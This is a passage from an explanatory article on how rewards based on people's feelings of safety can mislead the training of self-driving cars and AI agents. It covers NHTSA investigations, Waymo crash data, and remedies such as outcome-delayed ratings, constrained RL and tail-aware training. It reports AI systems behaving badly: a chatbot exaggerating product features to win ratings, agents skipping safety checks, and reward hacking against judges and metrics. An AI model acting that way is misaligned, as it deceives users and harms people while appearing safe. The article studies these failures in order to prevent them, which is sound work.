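These two kinds of driver would supply very different training data. Drivers who are ready to take over mark the car's mistakes by correcting them, while those who assume the car knows better let the mistakes pass. Good experiences turn the first kind of driver into the second. One participant who often took over said they felt more comfortable the more they drove. The counts are small, the participants were enthusiasts recruited through social media, and Suryana and colleagues had no recordings to check whether the situations were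 safe.

Being able to take over protects people only if they know when to do it. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which glare, dust or something similar had impaired the cameras, on which FSD relies entirely. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect that its cameras were impaired, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the impact. NHTSA wrote to Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) that the drivers may not have known that conditions had disabled part of the system. The investigation, which covers 3.2 million vehicles according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*, has not yet established a defect. Tesla's own analysis found that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

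A driver can see glare but can't see how it affects the car's camera. Drivers have learned to trust smooth steering, and the car keeps steering smoothly despite the glare, possibly until it hits something.

### Were these cars trained to feel safe?

The Tesla Autopilot and FSD cases show what happens when people feel safer than they are. NHTSA investigated crashes, warnings and controls, and its findings are about design. Nobody has shown that Tesla trained either system to make drivers feel safe, so the cases aren't evidence that a reward based on people's reactions caused this false sense of safety.

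Tesla has said publicly that it collects recordings from moments when drivers take over and uses them to improve its software. Engineers could use a takeover to find a difficult scene and then teach the car the correct response, in which case the driver's unease only helps them find the scene. Or they could reward the car for driving further without a takeover. Researchers used that reward to teach the small Renault to stay in its lane, but their car had a safety driver whose job was to watch. With drivers like those in the IIHS studies, a car could go further without a takeover because people were looking at their phones.

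Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, advertises comfortable rides, but its researchers have published a training method whose reward includes no term for people's reactions. The method combines imitation of human drivers with penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. This was research, so the cars in service may use something else.

### Robotaxis: safer than people think

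Waymo's cars have no driver who could become careless, and the company publishes their crash record. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes its latest analysis, which covers more than 220 million driverless miles up to March 2026. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas and counts every crash, regardless of fault. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025) describes an earlier analysis of Waymo's data by Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, who found similar results with less than half the mileage. IIHS has since made its own comparison, which GHSA, the association of state road safety offices, summarises in *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026).

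| Analysis | Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Slotkin, nearly 100 million miles | Serious injury or worse | 91% |
| Slotkin, nearly 100 million miles | Any injury | 80% |
| Waymo, over 220 million miles | Serious injury or worse | 94% |
| Waymo, over 220 million miles | Airbag deployed | 82% |
| Waymo, over 220 million miles | Any injury | 82% |
| IIHS | Reportable to the police | 68% |

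The lower figure from IIHS doesn't contradict the others, because it includes many minor crashes. Cautious driving prevents severe crashes more reliably than minor ones, especially minor ones caused by another driver.

The figure for serious injuries is based on few crashes. According to Waymo, its cars had 47 fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had. Combined with the 94% reduction, this implies about 3 crashes where 50 would be expected. With a count this low, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 82% to 99% because of chance alone, though even 82% would be a large improvement.

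Deaths are harder to assess because fatal crashes are rare. American drivers have about 1.2 fatal crashes, or slightly fewer, per 100 million miles, so they would probably have only two or three in 220 million miles. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have raised this problem and have also pointed out that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The results may not hold for country roads or for other companies' cars.

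Crash records also miss some dangers. In November 2026, CBT News reported that NHTSA was examining school-bus violations by Waymo's cars, and that most of the violations had happened after a software update meant to prevent them. A car that fails to stop for a school bus usually hits nobody, so the violation doesn't appear in crash statistics. Passengers may not mind it, since the danger is to the children.

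Public fear has not fallen as much as the crash rate. In an early 2025 survey by AAA, the motoring association, about six in ten US drivers said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car, and 13% said they would trust one, up from 9% a year earlier. People answered about self-driving cars in general, including models still being tested, so Waymo's record doesn't prove them wrong. But if they feel the same about Waymo's cars, they are afraid of a car that is much less likely to injure them than the one they drive now.

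This fear fits Slovic's account of dread. Passengers have no control, the technology is new, and a strange mistake by a driverless car gets far more publicity than an ordinary crash. Most of the people surveyed had probably never ridden in a driverless car, so a smoother ride could not have reassured them.

### The case for making people feel safe

People may refuse a system that frightens them, switch it off or interfere with it. A safe system that people fear may therefore prevent few injuries, which makes perceived safety a legitimate aim for engineers. If $q$ is the share of injuries that a system prevents when people use it, and $u$ is the share of driving for which they use it, the overall reduction is

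$$B = u\,q$$

as long as the trips are equally dangerous to begin with. Suppose that one car prevents 80% of injuries but frightens people, who use it for 20% of their driving. It prevents 16% of all injuries. A gentler car that prevents only 60% but appeals to people for half of their driving prevents 30%. Some loss of safety per mile is worth accepting if use grows by a larger factor.

Robotaxis are the best case for this argument. Their $q$ seems to be high, and it doesn't depend on how relaxed passengers are, because passengers have nothing to supervise. If robotaxis prevent 82% of injury crashes, people who take their own car out of fear give up most of that benefit. That is a reason to reassure them, for example by publishing crash records and offering rides, but not necessarily a reason to train the car on their feelings.

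The argument is much weaker for partial automation. If the IIHS results are right, $q$ is close to zero, so persuading more people to use these systems would prevent hardly any injuries. $q$ also depends on the driver's vigilance. If feeling safe makes drivers look away, as in the study of new Autopilot users, more reassurance can make $q$ negative, so that wider use does more harm. Drivers readily accepted Autopilot, and NHTSA objected to their unwarranted confidence in it.

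Nothing about the GPT-4o update suggests that fear was keeping people from good advice, either. Hundreds of millions of people were already using ChatGPT every week, and trial users liked the new version more, even though its answers were worse.

With driver assistance, the risk that uneasy drivers will interfere is a stronger reason to make the car feel safe than the risk that they will refuse to use it. The interviews with FSD users show that drivers take over when they are uneasy, and taking over isn't always safe. In 55 of the crashes that NHTSA analysed in detail, the driver seems to have switched off Autopilot's steering by accident while the cruise control stayed on. In 43 of those 55, the car crashed within five seconds. A car that gives drivers less reason to grab the wheel would avoid some of these crashes, but so would one that handles their corrections better.

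IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* compares cars that keep lane-centring active when the driver steers a little with cars that switch it off. Owners of the first kind were 40–48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in tense situations. These are survey answers, so drivers may behave differently on the road.

According to *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, most drivers found attention reminders and lockouts helpful and felt safer with them, though some found them annoying and tried to get around them. A developer who removed reminders because of complaints would be following the wishes of the drivers who most need them.

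Automatic emergency braking is probably the clearest success for the acceptance argument. IIHS says most drivers always leave such features on because they are unobtrusive until there is danger. If a fifth of drivers switched off a system that prevents 49% of front-to-rear crashes, the reduction across all drivers would drop to about 39%. So eliminating frightening false alarms also prevents crashes, provided the car still brakes when it has to. Engineers can learn from drivers' ratings which stops were frightening, but they would need to know what was on the road to identify the false alarms.

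## Tests of remedies: bringing the harm back into the reward

Engineers can't distinguish false alarms from necessary braking using drivers' ratings alone. Researchers have tried several ways to add information about actual harm to training. The simplest is to change when people give their ratings.

### Rating advice after seeing the outcome

People usually rate a chatbot's shopping advice before the product arrives. Their rating reflects what they expect of the product, and the advice shapes that expectation, so a chatbot can earn a better rating by exaggerating. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking for the rating only after the evaluator has seen how the purchase turned out.

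Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and letting people come to harm to collect training data would be unethical, so the method simulates the outcomes. A user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision. A language model predicts what happens next, and an evaluator uses that prediction to rate the conversation. The predicting model isn't given what the chatbot told the user, so the chatbot can't improve the predicted outcome by exaggerating.

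In the main experiment, a small chatbot could see the features of three products, but the user couldn't. Buying a product that lacked a required feature scored −1 and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable product scored up to 1, but less if a cheaper one was also suitable. A larger language model played the user, the evaluator and the outside world.

With immediate ratings, the chatbot's average satisfaction score reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the true value of its advice fell to −0.71. The chatbot told one customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When ratings were given after the simulated outcome, the true value rose to 0.18. The true value still reached 0.12 when the chatbot's own, smaller model predicted the outcomes, so the predictions don't have to be very good.

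Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, half of whom used each one.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Users' rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Users' rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before people knew the outcome, they rated the two chatbots almost equally. A company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better one.

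The study covered only ten shopping scenarios, and the chatbots' replies were written in advance, so the 200 ratings contain less information than 200 independent tests would. But the advantage was consistent across the scenarios. Nobody lost their own money, and a language model supplied all the ratings used in training.

The method also depends on how far ahead the simulation looks. If it covers $N$ steps, what it leaves out can change the comparison between two policies by at most

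$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}}{1-\gamma}\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})$$

where $\gamma$ is again the weight on a reward one step later, and $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest rewards for a single step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the simulation has to cover about 460 steps before this limit falls to the size of one step's reward range.

A more serious weakness is that the simulation has to include the harm. In the shop, the model mainly had to predict whether a product had the required feature. Predicting the effects of medical advice is much harder, and the model may share the chatbot's mistaken beliefs. Rare harm also remains a problem, because the researchers trained on 10,000 comparisons between two conversations, and a disaster that occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations would come up only about twice.

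An accurate simulation can reveal bad advice that the user would never have discovered. Long-term satisfaction, which OpenAI promised to weigh more heavily after the GPT-4o update, would miss such advice.

### A separate limit for safety

When a single reward adds up comfort, speed and safety, enough comfort can compensate for some extra danger. Constrained reinforcement learning prevents this trade by measuring danger separately and setting a limit on it:

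$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J_R$ is the expected task reward, $J_C$ is the expected safety cost and $d$ is the limit on that cost. During training, the algorithm multiplies the cost by a weight and subtracts the result from the reward. The weight grows while the cost exceeds the limit. If the limit allowed one crash per 50,000 trips, the driving style that crashes once in 10,000 trips would be unacceptable no matter how relaxed its passengers were.

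Somebody still has to define the cost, and in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) learn it from labels. An evaluator watches a run and labels each segment "unsafe" if it contains even one unsafe moment. Every moment gets the label of its segment. This mislabels harmless moments that share a segment with a dangerous one, but many of them also appear in safe segments. The method gives a moment a cost of 1 if it appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones, and otherwise 0. To save time, the evaluator labels only runs that contain new situations.

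On 7 of 11 simulated tasks, agents trained this way earned roughly 80% or more of the reward of the best agent trained with the true cost. In one navigation task with a cost limit of 40, they had an average cost of 35.1 and a reward of 24.7, while the best agent trained with the true cost had an average cost of 34.2 and a reward of 26.2. On another task, both methods slightly exceeded the limit.

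Chirra and colleagues also proved that the learned cost errs on the side of caution. A truly unsafe moment makes its whole segment unsafe, so with enough data the method never misses an unsafe moment. An agent that stays within the limit on the learned cost therefore also stays within it on the true cost.

The proof assumes that the evaluator never overlooks a danger. This held in the experiments because a script produced the labels from the true cost. The researchers acknowledge that human evaluators would be less reliable and recommend testing the method with them.

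Labels from real people are still perceptions. Suppose people label each moment separately and recognise a certain hazard only 40% of the time. They then label it "safe" more often than not, so the method gives it a cost of zero. Tightening the limit doesn't help, since the hazard doesn't count towards it. A car trained on labels from the New Zealand viewers, who overlooked the ditch, could satisfy even a limit of zero while speeding past ditches.

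A separate cost makes it easier to use different people for different judgements. Passengers could rate comfort while pedestrians or crash investigators label danger. That would address harm to people other than the rater.

### A controller that can overrule the teacher

People who train a car by taking the wheel can get tired or make mistakes. Huang, Sheng and Chen (2024), in *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*, therefore combine human teaching with a controller based on traffic models. One part of the controller decides when to change lanes. The other keeps a safe distance by calculating a desired gap to the vehicle ahead:

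$$s^* = s_0 + \max\!\left(0,\; vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}\right)$$

where $s_0$ is the gap when standing still, $v$ is the car's speed, $T$ is a time margin, $\Delta v$ is how much faster the car is than the vehicle ahead, $a$ is its maximum acceleration and $b$ is a comfortable rate of braking. With $s_0$ = 2 metres and $T$ = 1.5 seconds, a car travelling at 20 metres per second should stay 32 metres behind a vehicle moving at the same speed. If it is closing in at 5 metres per second, with $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, the desired gap grows to 67 metres.

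A human teacher watches the simulated car and takes over when necessary. The program then estimates the future reward of the teacher's action and of the controller's choice, and carries out the one with the higher estimate. The car learns from that action, so a bad decision by the teacher need not become part of the training.

The researchers compared experienced teachers, who had driven in the simulator for at least 20 hours, with beginners who had less than an hour's practice. The table also includes an earlier method that learns from people without the controller. Each time step the car spends in a collision counts as one safety violation, and the last column shows the average number of violations divided by the average distance.

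| Method | Teacher | Routes completed | Violations per run | Violations per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | None | 31% | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Human teaching alone | Experienced | 82% | 1.45 | 0.83 |
| Human teaching alone | Beginner | 75% | 1.88 | 1.26 |
| Teaching and controller | Experienced | 85% | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Teaching and controller | Beginner | 83% | 0.77 | 0.44 |

The controller made the biggest difference for beginners. Late in training, the program carried out about 60–70% of experienced teachers' actions but almost none of the beginners', so the controller had in effect replaced the beginners.

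Huang and colleagues claim that the car will perform at least as well as the controller even when human feedback is poor. Their theorem covers only the expected reward. In their simulator, that reward depends on progress, speed and reaching the destination, while a separate score counts collisions. The theorem also applies to the teacher and controller combined, not directly to the car that learns from them, and it assumes that the program correctly estimates which action is better.

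Cars trained by beginners completed far more routes than the controller but had more violations per run. Per 100 metres, the two were about equally safe. That is a good result for cars with poor teachers, but it doesn't rule out collisions. Each figure for the trained cars also comes from only three training runs.

The controller also sets a low standard. It often got stuck behind broken-down vehicles or traffic cones, and its distance formula doesn't account for ice or roadside poles. Its advantage is that fatigue and a false sense of safety don't affect it. A software agent can have a similar safeguard, such as a banking system that blocks any transfer above a fixed limit.

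### Why average reward favours skipping the check

In *TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026), software agents face dangers they can detect only by checking. In one task, a user asks an agent to delete three old database tables. This is usually harmless, but in one run out of ten, the tables contain the only copy of some recent prices. The agent can check first, which takes extra steps and lowers its reward.

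Suppose the danger is present with probability $p = 0.1$, harm lowers the reward by $\Delta = 1.5$ points, and checking always lowers it by 0.3 points. Deleting without checking loses only $p\Delta = 0.15$ points on average, so training to maximize average reward teaches the agent not to check.

Dong and colleagues instead assume that users dislike rare disasters more than the average suggests. They give bad outcomes exponentially more weight, so that the loss from acting without checking becomes

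$$\ell_\kappa = \frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\!\left(1 - p + p\,e^{\kappa\Delta}\right)$$

where $\kappa$ measures how strongly the user dislikes risk. With $\kappa = 2$, the loss is 0.53 points, and checking becomes worthwhile.

In this example, raising the penalty for harm above 3 points would make checking better on average. But GRPO, a widely used training method for language models, has the model attempt each request several times and rescales the rewards by how much they vary within that group. If one of 32 attempts ends in disaster, its rescaled score can't fall below about −5.6, however large the penalty. In groups without a disaster, attempts that skipped the check still score higher. When the researchers multiplied the penalties by eight, the models still caused harm in 94–96% of the dangerous episodes.

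Tail-aware post-training, or TAP, rescales the rewards in the same way but then applies the exponential weights, so the model learns mostly from the worst attempts. Dong and colleagues compared it with ordinary GRPO and with a version that limits the rate of harm, both on their own task set, SafeTask, and on an adapted public test, CAPE-Bench. The figures are the percentage of dangerous episodes in which the model caused harm.

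| Test | Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with a harm limit | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeTask | Qwen | 91.6 | 99.7 | 99.1 | 66.5 |
| SafeTask | OLMo | 84.8 | 99.3 | 97.2 | 81.6 |
| SafeTask | Gemma | 78.9 | 99.0 | 96.8 | 56.9 |
| CAPE-Bench | Qwen | 31.2 | 86.3 | 91.4 | 0.0 |
| CAPE-Bench | OLMo | 34.4 | 86.1 | 71.5 | 27.9 |
| CAPE-Bench | Gemma | 50.6 | 98.6 | 67.6 | 25.4 |

TAP reduced harm in every case, but by very different amounts. On CAPE-Bench, Qwen learned to ask for permission almost every time. On SafeTask, where about 12% of episodes were dangerous, the share of all Qwen's episodes that ended in harm fell only from about 11% to 8%. In the task with the old tables, Qwen deleted them in all three dangerous episodes, as it had before training. In most cases, the models completed nearly as many harmless tasks as after GRPO, or more, so they didn't become safer by refusing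 to work.

Every model trained with the harm limit was more dangerous than before training. This suggests that a separate safety cost may not be enough, but it is weak evidence against such limits in general. The weight on the cost grows only while the agent exceeds the limit, and 20–40 training steps may have been too few for it to grow large enough.

Ordinary training also failed partly because of how the test was designed. The researchers kept only SafeTask tasks in which acting directly earned more on average than the best safe approach, and they set the penalty for checking on CAPE-Bench so that acting directly had the same advantage. Most SafeTask requests also told the agent to use as few steps as possible. GRPO therefore produced the behaviour that the reward favoured. The experiment shows that changing how training combines rewards can change behaviour, but it does not show how often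 real rewards favour skipping a check.

Caution also has a downside, so somebody has to decide how much of it is worthwhile. In a simple investment test using American returns since 1927, GRPO chose shares, which returned 12.2% on average, while TAP chose Treasury bills, which returned 3.3%.

For the two driving styles compared earlier, exponential weighting would make a large difference. With $\kappa = 1$, the safer style wins if

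$$e^C - 1 > 556\,(e - 1)$$

so a crash needs to cost only about 7 times as much as an uneasy trip, instead of 556 times.

But weighting can't increase the influence of a crash that isn't in the data. If 10% of episodes are dangerous, 97% of groups of 32 contain at least one, but if a car crashes once in 10,000 trips, only 0.3% of such groups contain a crash. Engineers can stage dangers more often than they occur, though only dangers that somebody has thought of. On CAPE-Bench, the researchers made 40% of the training episodes dangerous, then gave those episodes less weight so that training still reflected the intended rate of 10%.

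TAP also needs a reward that already measures harm. If the reward came from passengers' reactions, TAP would magnify the most unpleasant experiences, including a terrifying emergency stop that saved a child. It would do nothing about a danger that nobody noticed.

### Checking the trained agent's own behaviour

Each of these methods still requires measuring harm after training, because a reward that correlates with the true objective before training may no longer do so afterward. In a driving example from *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a policy trained on such a reward did worse on the true objective than typical human drivers.

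*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) summarises one remedy, which is to keep the agent close to its original behaviour when the correlation is weak. This limits the damage, but using it requires knowing the correlation, which means measuring harm anyway.

For an agent trained on people's reactions, an audit could work as follows:

1. Save a copy of the agent before this training starts, and more copies as it continues.
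2. Let every copy act in the same test situations. Old recordings can't reveal behaviour that the agent learned later.
3. Include hazards that people can't sense, such as ice that looks like ordinary floor, a dirty camera or a tool that fails without an error message.
4. Measure people's reactions and the harm separately, and count harm to bystanders. The measure of harm should come from something that played no part in the reward, such as a collision sensor or a bank's records.
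5. If a person will supervise the agent, test them together and see how many of its mistakes the person catches.

The main warning sign is that people feel safer with each successive copy of the agent while harm does not fall. Wen and colleagues found this pattern in their programming experiment by running tests that the judges had not seen.

This pattern doesn't always mean that training has gone wrong. A robot that stops making sudden but harmless movements will also reassure people without reducing harm. The auditor therefore has to look at visible and hidden hazards separately. Suppose collisions with visible hazards fall from 20 to 10 per 1,000 runs, while collisions with hidden ones rise from 5 to 15. The total stays at 25, but collisions have tripled in the situations where people can't protect themselves.

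Staged hazards show how an agent copes with known problems, but not how often it will crash in normal use. If the agent crashes with probability $p$ on each trip, the chance of no crash in $n$ trips is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a rate of $p$ or more with 95% confidence, this chance has to be at most 5%:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Under the statistical rule of three, showing that a car crashes less than once in 100,000 trips takes about 300,000 trips without a crash. One test car making 20 trips a day would need 41 years, while a hundred cars would need five months. If one crash occurs, the test needs about 474,000 trips in total.

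Even a good car that crashes only once in a million trips has a 26% chance of failing this test by crashing at least once in 300,000 trips. The calculation also assumes that the test trips resemble later use and that the car's behaviour stays the same. After a major software update, the old trips are weaker evidence. Showing that a car has fewer than 1.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for American drivers, would take even more driving, about 250 million miles without a fatal crash.

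### Counting near misses

Near misses are more common than crashes, so they provide evidence sooner. A common measure is time to collision, the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it. A car 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 3 seconds.

Suppose there are 100 near misses, defined as a time to collision below 1.5 seconds, for every crash. A crash rate of 1 in 100,000 trips then corresponds to a near-miss rate of 1 in 1,000, and 3,000 trips without a near miss would be enough to rule out a rate that high. An agent can also learn from time to collision before any crash happens, and the measure doesn't require anyone to feel afraid.

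Estimating the crash rate from near misses works only if the ratio of near misses to crashes stays the same, and training on near misses can change that ratio. If training eliminates 90% of near misses but only 10% of crashes, the ratio falls from 100 to about 11. An engineer who still assumed a ratio of 100 would underestimate the crash rate by a factor of nine.

A car that follows too closely could produce this result. If it drives 5 metres behind another car and both are travelling at 30 metres per second, it isn't getting closer, so its time to collision is infinite. But if the car in front brakes hard and the one behind starts braking equally hard half a second later, the second car needs 15 metres more to stop, three times the gap it has. Time to collision doesn't reflect this danger, but the gap in seconds, here about 0.17, does. The distance formula in the controller Huang and colleagues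 used would also require a much larger gap, 47 metres with the values used above.

Another possible trick is for a car to brake hard to keep a safe distance in front, which makes the driver behind more likely to hit it. Cars with antilock brakes seem to have been hit from behind more often on wet roads. So the auditor has to measure what happens on every side of the car. The auditor also needs sensors separate from the car's own, because a car blinded by glare can't calculate the time to a collision with a lorry it hasn't detected.

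Keeping some near-miss measures out of the reward makes them harder to game. But an engineer who trains many versions and always releases the one with the best audit score is, in effect, training on the audit too.
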